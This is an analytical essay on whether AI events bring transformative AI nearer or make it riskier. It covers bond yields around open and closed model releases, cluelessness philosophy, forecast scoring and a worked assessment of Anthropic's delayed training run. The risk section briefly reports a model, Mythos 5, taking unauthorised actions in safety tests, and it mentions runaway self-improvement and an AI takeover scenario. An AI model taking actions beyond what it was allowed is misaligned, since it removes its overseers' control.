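Forecasters on Metaculus lose little except reputation when they are wrong, while bond investors lose money. Some economists therefore treat bond prices as a more serious indication of what people expect from AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying the bond at its current price and holding it until the borrower repays it.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tests whether bond yields change when developers release new AI models. This event study compares a bond's yield 15 trading days before each release with its yield 15 trading days after. The comparison starts before the release because news of it may leak early. Yields also respond to inflation, government borrowing and wars, so a single release shows very little. Over many releases, the effects of other news should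 roughly cancel out, as long as releases don't tend to fall when yields are about to move for other reasons.

They found that long-term US yields usually fell around an AI model release. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports their estimate that the 2023 and 2024 releases together left these yields, which averaged about 4.25%, 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. In their economic model, a fall that large could mean that investors had cut the yearly chance they gave to "bliss or doom" (extreme abundance or extinction) by three percentage points. It could also mean that investors expected consumption to grow 0.6 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly. Both readings are strange, because forecasters were predicting earlier dates for AGI over the same period.

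Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained model private and sells access. Björkegren added open models. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. The changes below are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Measure | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
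|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term government bonds, median change | Down about 10 | Up about 10 | About 20 |
| 30-year government bonds, regression | Down 13–18 | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year inflation-protected bonds, regression | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect almost disappeared. If each release had moved yields by 10 basis points, 24 falls and 23 rises would have lowered them by 10 points in total, whereas the earlier study had found a fall of 150. AI releases seem to have had either an enormous effect on yields or almost none, depending mainly on whether the sample includes open models.

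The regression accounts for overlapping releases. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number in the whole period, so many days fell within several windows. The regression estimates how much each kind of release contributed to the change on those days and compares the result with the general trend in yields.

The difference between open and closed models is the most reliable result. Björkegren also drew thousands of random samples from the release dates, ignoring which models were open, and these rarely produced so large a gap. The rise around open models is less certain on its own, and some of his tests couldn't distinguish it from the trend.

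### Why the yields moved

Yields probably didn't reflect how soon investors expected transformative AI. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates by similar amounts around both kinds of release. If yields had mainly reflected the expected time to AGI, they should have moved in the same direction each time.

Björkegren suggests that companies might invest differently after open and closed model releases. A company can adapt an open model itself, perhaps by building its own computing cluster, and may borrow to do so. More borrowing would push yields up. After a closed release, much of the investment may come from large technology companies that already have plenty of cash. This explanation does not depend on anyone's beliefs about superintelligence.

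Inflation seems to explain part of the movement. The gap between open and closed releases is little more than half as large for inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Investors may also have different views about who will profit from open and closed models, or about how quickly each will spread through the economy. They might even think that open models make extinction more likely, as some critics do, but the yields alone can't show this.

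The timing could also be coincidental. Yields began to move about seven trading days before a release, perhaps because news of it had leaked, or perhaps because developers happened to release more open models when yields were rising for other reasons. Björkegren checked whether a model's performance, distance from the frontier or Chinese origin could explain the pattern, and none consistently did. However, he had few releases to study, and notes that much more data will become available as AI develops.

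### The same yield for abundance and extinction

Even a perfect measure of AI's effect on yields would not show whether investors thought the risk had risen. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) that interest rates should rise if people expect either great wealth or extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be rich or dead in ten years, so borrowers must offer a higher return to persuade them to lend.

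A simplified version of the theory gives the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, as

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

| What investors expect | ρ | δ | γ | g | Interest rate |
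|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| Faster growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1 | 5% | 6% |
| Ordinary growth, high extinction risk | 1% | 3% | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| Slower growth, some extinction risk | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% | 3% |

An economist who saw the rate rise from 3% to 6% couldn't tell whether investors had become very hopeful about growth or very frightened of extinction. In the last row, investors are more worried about extinction and less hopeful about growth than at the start, but the rate is the same. So an unchanged rate doesn't prove that investors ignored AI.

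Investors who expect extinction also have no good way to profit from being right, because they can't collect their winnings afterwards. The most they can do is borrow and spend more beforehand, and banks limit how much they can borrow. The people most worried about AI may control little of the money in the bond market. Yields could remain low because few investors have thought seriously about extinction, in which case low yields would be weak evidence that the danger is small.

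Share prices could in principle help show whether investors hope for abundance or fear extinction, because abundance should increase company profits and extinction would end them. But higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today, so share prices could fall even if investors expected abundance. Björkegren's results for shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024 the main US share index did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but over his full sample the difference was roughly zero.

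## Why judgements of direction are unreliable

An event can speed up AI one year and slow it down the next, so two people who agree on every fact may disagree about its direction if they assess its effect up to different dates. People judging direction also have to allow for effects nobody can foresee, and many of them have a stake in the answer.

### Warnings that helped create AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for about twenty years that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. He founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000 to speed AI up, but changed its purpose when he came to see the danger. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the institute's annual conference, partly because they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, who helped fund the institute. Thiel became one of the first investors in their new company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

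Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Within weeks Elon Musk recommended it and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic.

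Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He may have enjoyed saying this about one of the harshest critics of companies like OpenAI, and the claim is hard to believe because Yudkowsky built none of the models. But Altman's email to Musk suggests that worry about AI was one motive for founding OpenAI.

Whether the warnings did good or harm depends on when one stops counting.

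| Stop at the end of | What the warnings had helped to bring about | Distance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A small institute and some worried readers | Little change | Slightly lower |
| 2015 | Money for DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI, the first large grants for safety research | Nearer | Unclear |
| 2020 | Safety teams inside the leading companies | Nearer | Perhaps lower |
| 2022 | ChatGPT and the start of a commercial race | Nearer | Probably higher |
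| November 2026 | Faster research at Anthropic, but also outside evaluators and serious bills in Congress | Nearer | Disputed |

The entries for risk are rough judgements, and a reader could dispute any of them. The warnings probably brought transformative AI nearer, though nobody knows by how much. Much of the investment would have come without them, because large companies started hiring people who could build neural networks after one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. If the developers' recent calls to slow down lead to an enforced limit, someone assessing the warnings' effect up to 2035 might even conclude that they delayed the technology overall.

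There is no natural date to stop counting an event's consequences, so people can choose one that suits their view. A critic of Yudkowsky can judge his influence by what had happened when ChatGPT was released, while an admirer can wait for an AI treaty before judging it.

### Arguments that keep reversing

Musk and Altman had read the warnings about AI and responded by co-founding OpenAI as a rival to the leading project, which the people giving the warnings didn't want. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave in the month his book appeared, Bostrom (2014) said he would prefer AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would. He also wanted the leading project to be years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down at the end.

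The talk is about "crucial considerations", which are arguments or facts that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. For example, a hiker working out how much water to carry may discover that her compass needle has come loose. Even if her water calculations are correct, she no longer knows which way to walk.

Bostrom calls a series of such reversals a deliberation ladder, and his main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to. Someone will develop it eventually, though, and it would be better if responsible people did, so funding looks right again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. Against that, nobody prepares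 seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, so it might be best to start at once. Then again, superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, which is a reason to oppose the funding. But doing so would annoy scientists whose help one needs, so it may be better to keep quiet.

Altman's email and many arguments for racing stop at the third of these steps, while many arguments for pausing stop at the second. Bostrom saw no reason to think his own list was complete. He suggested that people avoid actions they can't undo, and that they change their minds less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another argument may soon reverse its conclusion.

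Bostrom found even ordinary improvements hard to judge. If a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list, everyone there works slightly more efficiently. That might speed up AI progress by a tiny amount, and he thought it could make the world worse in expectation. He was equally unsure about economic growth, and about preventing medium-sized disasters, since a disaster might lead people to build better protections.

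### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea which of their actions will turn out best. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), his reasoning is that many actions affect which people come to exist, each of those people affects countless others, and nobody can trace the results. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

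Greaves gives an example of this in *Cluelessness*. Someone stops to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at a different time, so they delay or hurry the strangers they meet by a few seconds. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the woman.

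Such effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects cancel only partly. Suppose that helping the woman does 5 units of good and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit. The later effects will typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 units, so the chance that helping her turns out better overall is only about 52%.

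Its expected value is still 5 units, because each later effect is as likely to be good as bad. Greaves therefore thinks that this "simple" kind of cluelessness needn't worry anyone who chooses by expected value. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, agrees that high stakes we can't see don't change ordinary expected-value verdicts.

This answer relies on giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. That rule leads to contradictions if applied carelessly. If all you know about a book is that its cover has one colour, you might put the chance of red at one half (red or not red) or at one in ten (if you list ten colours). Lenman rejected the rule for similar reasons. Greaves replies that the rule only needs limits. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the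 22nd century, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping her does, and it would be strange to think one more probable than the other.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls a case "complex" when there are specific reasons to think that one action has better long-run effects and specific reasons to think that the alternative does, but it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no justification for assuming that they cancel out.

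News about AI involves both kinds. When a company releases a model a day late, engineers go home at different times and different children are born, but we can ignore these effects. Chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, but they may also encourage China to build its own chip industry and make a joint slowdown harder to agree on. None of these effects has a matching opposite, so we can't ignore them. Most arguments about whether an event raises or lowers AI risk are complex in this way.

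Distance from transformative AI is often easier to argue about than direction. If a company stops a training run for two weeks, its next model will probably come a little later, and there is no equally good reason to expect it earlier. Effects over longer periods are harder to judge, because over ten years the same halt might lead to a new law or drive the company's best researchers to a rival.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The distinction may well be blurred, but chip controls are clearly a complex case. Greaves herself has doubts about how much complex cases should worry people. A government deciding whether to raise taxes and a student choosing a degree also have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most people accept this and still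 decide.

### Estimating anyway

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a one-year delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. She thinks the extra preparation would lower it by 1 to 3 percentage points. Other dangers during the year would add 0.1 points, and the chance that a careless developer takes the lead would add 0 to 1.5 points. On her estimates, the delay could raise the risk by as much as 0.6 points or lower it by as much as 2.9.

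She could take the middle of the range, 1.15 points, and say that the delay helps. This gives her something to act on, and others can later check how good her estimates are. But she may have no reason to prefer the middle to any other point. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone who has thought for a long time about whether a pause in AI would lower the risk. If forced to guess, he would say yes, but the guess feels arbitrary.

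His position is different from thinking the odds are exactly equal. If he thought that, one more sensible person endorsing the pause should persuade him to support it. Most people in his position would still be undecided. Greaves makes a related point with the fable of the donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay. The donkey knows the piles are equally good, so it should simply pick one. Someone who doesn't know whether a pause would prevent a catastrophe or cause one has a better reason than the donkey to feel uneasy.

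The forecaster could instead keep the whole range. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* considers a rule under which an option is acceptable unless some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Here both delaying and not delaying would be acceptable, which reflects the forecaster's uncertainty but gives little help in choosing. Keeping the whole range also has a drawback for judging news, because a forecaster who always includes both directions can never be wrong about direction.

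The forecaster can't say whether delay helps in general, so a narrower claim that holds across the range is more useful. On her assumptions, if a treaty made every serious developer stop, no careless rival could take the lead, and the delay would lower the risk by between 0.9 and 2.9 points.

### The effects nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, would object that all these ranges are too narrow because they cover only the effects the forecaster has thought of. He calls the missing part "unawareness". Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only vaguely. He argues that to prefer an action for the sake of everyone it will ever affect, you need some reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. He thinks nobody has such a reason for any action.

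He also denies that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering one should change what you expect of the others, so there is no reason to assume that they balance exactly. People may also be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting. The history of AI safety gives his argument some support. When Yudkowsky began, the possibility that warning about AI would persuade rich people to start AI companies was not a prominent concern.

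DiGiovanni claims that the total good of the universe doesn't give us reasons to act, but rules against lying and the wish to help people nearby still do.

DiGiovanni considers an objection he attributes to Ngo, that people are unaware of some consequences of every decision they make, yet they aren't clueless about every decision. He replies that cluelessness begins when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. People understand what causes what in everyday life and have a record of success to go on, but they have neither for the far future.

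If that reply is right, we can still judge a good deal of AI news. An estimate of how far a two-week halt delays the next model is well below the threshold, because developers have released many models and outsiders know roughly what it takes to train one. An estimate of how the halt affects the next thousand years is far above the threshold, and a claim about AI risk over the next five years falls in between. I trust the direction of such a five-year claim only when one effect is much larger than the rest.

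Limiting a claim to a stated period therefore makes it more reliable, but the claim still doesn't cover the event's total effect. Philosophers who recommend "bracketing" go further and say that people should base their decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. A person can use the five-year estimate without accepting bracketing, as long as she fixes the period before she knows how the event turned out. Otherwise she can choose an end date to suit her conclusion, like Yudkowsky's critic and his admirer.

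In August 2026 a forum for people interested in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible, held a competition for the best reply to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The three judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was a judge, so the panel was not neutral, though the other two agreed.

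The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can sometimes rule out an option without knowing the probabilities. The invented figures below illustrate how. They give the change in risk in percentage points.

| | Rivals join | Rivals don't join |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 4 lower | 4 higher |
| Pause that exempts military projects | 1 lower | 3 higher |
| No pause | No change | No change |

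The pause with an exemption is a mistake whatever the chance that rivals join, even though it beats no pause if they are very likely to join and beats a full pause if they are very unlikely to. Tossing a coin between a full pause and no pause lowers the risk by 2 points on average if rivals join and raises it by 2 if they don't, which is one point better than the pause with an exemption in both cases. The table doesn't help anyone choose between a full pause and no pause.

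Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing a yes-or-no judgement with a degree of support. One version of his score divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by half their combined width. A score of 1 or more means the ranges don't overlap. The forecaster's one-year delay, compared with no change, scores 1.15 divided by 1.75, or about 0.66, which is fairly strong support. One of the judges quoted in *Results* objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague for the score to help much. For example, if the worst case were a rise of 2 points instead of 0.6, the score would fall to 0.18.

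### Who is judging

People with opposite views could each find support in Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier and the quick backing it got from other heads of AI companies. One reading is that the people who can see unreleased models are frightened by them. Senator Bernie Sanders took the danger seriously enough to demand that the companies actually pause. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, sees such alarm as a way to shut out smaller competitors. A third reading is that warnings about a product's power are good advertising, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares.

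These readings can all be partly true. Amodei could be sincerely worried and also benefit from rules that his company can afford to follow. Ferguson has an interest too, since he serves a president who opposes anything that might hold the industry back. So do organisations that campaign on AI safety, which find it easier to raise money when people are alarmed. These interests are a reason to check the claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

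The calls themselves are weak evidence about motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one might both make them. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Suppose one reader thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI's concern is sincere, and another puts it at 20%. OpenAI then shelves a model it had planned to sell, and both readers agree that a sincere company is twice as likely as a cynical one to do this. The first reader should move to 89% and the second to 33%. They still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. If the second reader instead lowers his estimate, he needs to explain why a company that was only pretending would be more likely to give up the sales.

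People can also disagree about direction because some are asking what an event shows about AI progress and others are asking how it will change that progress. An essay in which insiders ask to slow down suggests that AI is more advanced than outsiders thought, which should move a forecast earlier. But if the request succeeds, AI will arrive later than it otherwise would have. A reader who reports only the point that fits his view can present the essay as proof that AI development is speeding up or that it is slowing down.

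Dramatic events also get more attention than the dull ones that undo them. The first of OpenAI's two halts in 2026, in August, made headlines, while the restart of its largest run on 28 August was a detail in the company's own account. Someone who follows only headlines will miss many of the restarts and think AI development is slower than it is.

A vivid event can also change how a person feels without giving them much new information. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that a danger seems more real at a gut level when you encounter it directly, and that he now gives less weight to his gut's scepticism about an AI catastrophe. Conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, limits how predictable such shocks can be. Someone who now puts the risk at 10% can't consistently think it more than 50%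 likely that the next frightening demonstration will raise her estimate to 20% or above, because the average would then be more than 10% even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case.

### Keeping score

A claim that an event moved transformative AI further away is harder to score than a prediction about a date, because nobody can observe the world in which the event didn't happen. Forecasters can score a date prediction once that date arrives, and the AI Futures Project has graded its scenario against what happened in 2025.

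Conditional forecasts written before the event can supply part of the missing comparison. Suppose that in mid-September 2026 two forecasters had each estimated the chance that OpenAI would release a new flagship model by the end of November.

| | If OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 80% |
| Second forecaster | 65% | 75% |

The first forecaster thinks a halt would matter a great deal, and the second thinks it would matter little. OpenAI halted that training in late September, its second halt of the year, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%, and the second scores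 0.12.

One result can't show that the second forecaster understands halts better, and it doesn't test the right-hand column. To test both columns, forecasters would have to write such pairs for many possible events, some of which happen and some of which don't. A forecaster who gets the direction right 60% of the time needs about 150 independent calls to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that she is better than random guessing. At 70% she needs fewer than 40.

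Companies usually halt training because something has gone wrong, and that fault might have delayed the model even without a halt, so the difference between the two columns can't all be attributed to the halt. The best time to write the forecast is after the fault is known but before the company has decided what to do about it.

Forecasters can't wait for a catastrophe to test their estimates of its risk, since even one would be unacceptable and might leave nobody to check the estimates. They can instead test their predictions of other outcomes, chosen in advance, such as whether a developer fixes a reported fault within three months or whether outside evaluators can still read a model's reasoning a year later. A forecaster who is often wrong about these probably deserves less trust when she says that an event has made the world safer.

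## One event judged step by step: Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Headlines called this a slowdown, some critics called it a publicity stunt, and the company's shares rose 16% that day. Judging what the delay did to distance and risk takes six steps:

1. Fix the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the decision.
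2. Separate what the event reveals about AI from what it causes.
3. Estimate how much time the developer loses.
4. Estimate how much time the world loses, given what rivals and governments do.
5. Trace the effects on risk in both directions.
6. Give separate verdicts on distance and risk, with a confidence for each and the evidence that would change it.

### What Anthropic announced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks developers must slow down enough to stay safe. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first main stage of training, in November. It will now begin in January at the earliest and use the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’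 on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough. Research continues on a smaller scale, which Amodei says, in a footnote included in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work from teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

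The company also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a new model before developers use it to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

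### Step 1: the baseline

Anthropic had decided to delay the run at least five weeks before the headlines. As Tech Trenches points out, the company told investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A forecaster who had read the prospectus already expected most of the delay. On 30 November she learned that it would last up to two weeks longer than the minimum given there, and that Anthropic was adding a waiting period and a plan for legislation.

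To estimate what the decision caused, though, she should compare the actual world with one in which Anthropic never made the decision. One commentator quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) thinks the two would look the same. He thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the slip as restraint, in which case the decision didn't delay anything.

Nobody outside the company can check the original date, so the charge is hard to rule out. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The rest of this assessment assumes that pretraining would have begun in November.

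Häggström has a different objection to the baseline. He thinks Anthropic should compare its plan with abandoning the project, and by that standard a delay of a few weeks is tiny. His comparison matters for judging whether Amodei is acting well, but it doesn't change how much Anthropic's actual decision delays transformative AI.

### Step 2: what the announcement reveals

The delay slows Anthropic's research, but the reasons for it suggest the research is advancing quickly. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to in the near future. A company whose progress had stalled would have little reason to adopt a waiting period to guard against runaway self-improvement. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of a frontier model, which suggests its best model is ahead of what the public has seen.

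These facts should move a forecast slightly earlier, if at all. Readers of METR's assessment already knew how fast Anthropic was moving. A reader could believe that the decision delayed the technology and still leave her forecast unchanged after the announcement, because the small delay could offset the small signs of faster progress.

The announcement might also show how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, but only if the delay hurts the company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, which seems to suggest that investors didn't think it would. If investors reward caution, a company that cared only about its share price would also announce a delay.

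However, one day's rise is poor evidence of what investors thought. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The shares were up only about 8% in early trading, so about half the rise came later. They had also fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile, and had recovered by about a quarter before the essay appeared. Anthropic had chosen the delay weeks earlier, when it was still warning investors that safety measures could cost it revenue, so the delay is modest evidence of sincerity regardless of what the shares did afterwards.

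### Step 3: Anthropic's lost time

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese developers at six to 12 months at most. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be half of that lead.

Smaller experiments can recover some of the lost time. Researchers can test more ideas before the large run begins, so the run may start with better algorithms, and the company can use the idle chips for other work. If this recovers a third of the six weeks, Anthropic loses four. If it extends the delay to twelve weeks and again recovers a third, it loses eight.

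Moving staff causes a separate slowdown, which lasts for as long as they stay away from their old work. If they make up a tenth of the people who improve Anthropic's models, algorithms would improve about 5% more slowly in the simple model where researchers and computing power matter equally. At the growth rates used earlier, algorithms account for about two-fifths of progress, so overall progress would slow by about 2%, or eight days over a year. The slowdown could be larger because the group includes several of the most senior people on those teams.

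Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Assume that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take 11.2 days with the new one, so each wait delays research by 2.8 days. Over three generations of models, the waits would add up to a delay of a little over eight days. The delay would be even shorter if Anthropic already spends some of those two weeks testing the model before its researchers use it.

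Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation and still finds that the wait has almost no value. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from becoming superintelligent and taking control of the world. A 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days. He assumes that progress stops during the waits and doesn't speed up afterwards to catch up, and he warns that six generations may be a large overestimate.

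With the old model still in use, the same six waits would add a total of 17 days if each new model makes research 25% faster, or 42 days if each makes it twice as fast. The total approaches Häggström's 84 days only if the old models are almost useless compared with the new ones. His figure is therefore close to an upper limit for six generations, which strengthens his complaint that the wait is too short. The figure doesn't include the postponed training run, which delays Anthropic by more than three of these waits combined.

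### Step 4: the world's lost time

Because Anthropic's competitors are close, a six-week delay sets Anthropic back considerably but does little to delay transformative AI. A pause by one company delays transformative AI by at most the lead that company would have had when it got there, so the direct delay here is between zero and four weeks.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, around the time Anthropic's run should have started. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 frontier model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz called the feedback on it remarkably positive. The release shows that Google is close enough to gain from a rival's pause, although Anthropic's delay can't have helped Google build Neon, because Google must have trained it earlier.

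Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, also said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic can't slow that process across the industry by waiting on its own.

If Anthropic had a 40% chance of being first to reach transformative AI, the expected direct delay is 40% of 28 days, or about 11 days. The 40% figure is more than an equal share among the three leading US companies because METR found such rapid progress at Anthropic. The 11-day estimate is slightly too high, since a rival might overtake Anthropic within those four weeks.

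A law could add to this by slowing all the leading US companies at once. The midpoint of Amodei's proposed wait is 75 days. If Congress imposed a wait of that length on each of three generations of models, and the waits stopped progress completely, the total delay would be 225 days. If Anthropic's essay and example raise the chance of such a law by five percentage points, they add an expected delay of 5% of 225 days, or about 11 days, the same as the delay from postponing the run.

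| Source of delay | Days Anthropic loses | Expected days the world loses |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed training run | 28 | 11 |
| Staff moved for a year | 8 | 3 |
| Three 14-day waits | 8 | 3 |
| Five-point higher chance of a law | Not included | 2 to 11 |
| Total | 44 | 19 to 28 |

The law's lower figure of 2 days assumes, as before, that the old models keep working during each wait and that new ones are 25% faster. A law could also let an agency lengthen the wait and block the training of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, as Amodei wants.

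The five points are a guess at the added chance that Congress passes a law, not the total chance. When Amodei published, Congress already had three serious bills before it, and Democrats had just won both houses. But Amodei named no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump and the Chinese government had both rejected his September proposals.

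Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the wait. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares enforcement with arms control. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the companies could check which jobs use a new model, though they would have to decide whether each job counted as safety work. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* covers an OpenAI proposal that developers publish their models' perplexity, which is roughly how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen. That could show how fast models improve, but not how much AI contributed to the improvement.

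If US companies were the only ones to obey the law, 225 days would use up most or all of the lead that Amodei estimates the United States has over China. Mowshowitz thinks the real lead is larger, especially if it is judged by whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier themselves. On his view, the United States could slow down for longer and still be ahead, and fear of China is a weaker reason to reject a slowdown.

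### Step 5: the effects on risk

Anthropic has faults to fix. An unauthorised group got into its Mythos Preview model in April, on the day the company announced it. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions by AI models. Stronger protection for its model weights would make it harder for a less careful developer, or a government, to steal a frontier model and skip years of work.

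Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The total is a poor measure of how much safer the company has become, because a trivial bug counts the same as one that would let a thief copy a model. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry. If so, other developers probably have thousands of similar flaws, and Anthropic would have made some of its repairs without the delay.

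But a rival is now slightly more likely to build transformative AI first. The risk model used earlier allows a rough comparison of these effects. A year's delay lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, so three weeks lower it by about 0.05. If Anthropic's chance of being first falls from 40% to 38%, and its rivals' AI is 5 points riskier than Anthropic's, the risk rises by 0.1 points. If the extra safety work also cuts the risk from Anthropic's own AI from 20% to 19.5%, the total risk falls by about 0.2 points, since the work helps only if Anthropic is first.

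| Effect | Change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three more weeks to prepare | 0.05 lower |
| Rival more likely to arrive first | 0.10 higher |
| Extra safety work at Anthropic | 0.20 lower |
| Total | 0.15 lower |

The total depends almost entirely on the last two assumptions. If the safety work achieves only a quarter as much, the benefit disappears. If Anthropic would have done all of that work anyway, the delay raises the risk by 0.05 points. If its rivals are just as careful, the delay lowers the risk by 0.25 points. Critics would say Anthropic's own record is a reason to doubt the 5-point gap.

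Amodei would object that this leaves out the example Anthropic sets. He has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because they attract good staff and customers. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits a tension in his strategy, because Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

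Some evidence supports him. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them everything the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, and that encouraging others to copy them doesn't justify speeding up the race.

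His main complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. This matters for the half-point assumption, because a hundred more people working on safety should help noticeably if careful engineering can make AI safe, but may achieve very little before January if it can't.

Some opponents think the proposed law would itself be the danger. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it off. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and then keep out newcomers. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

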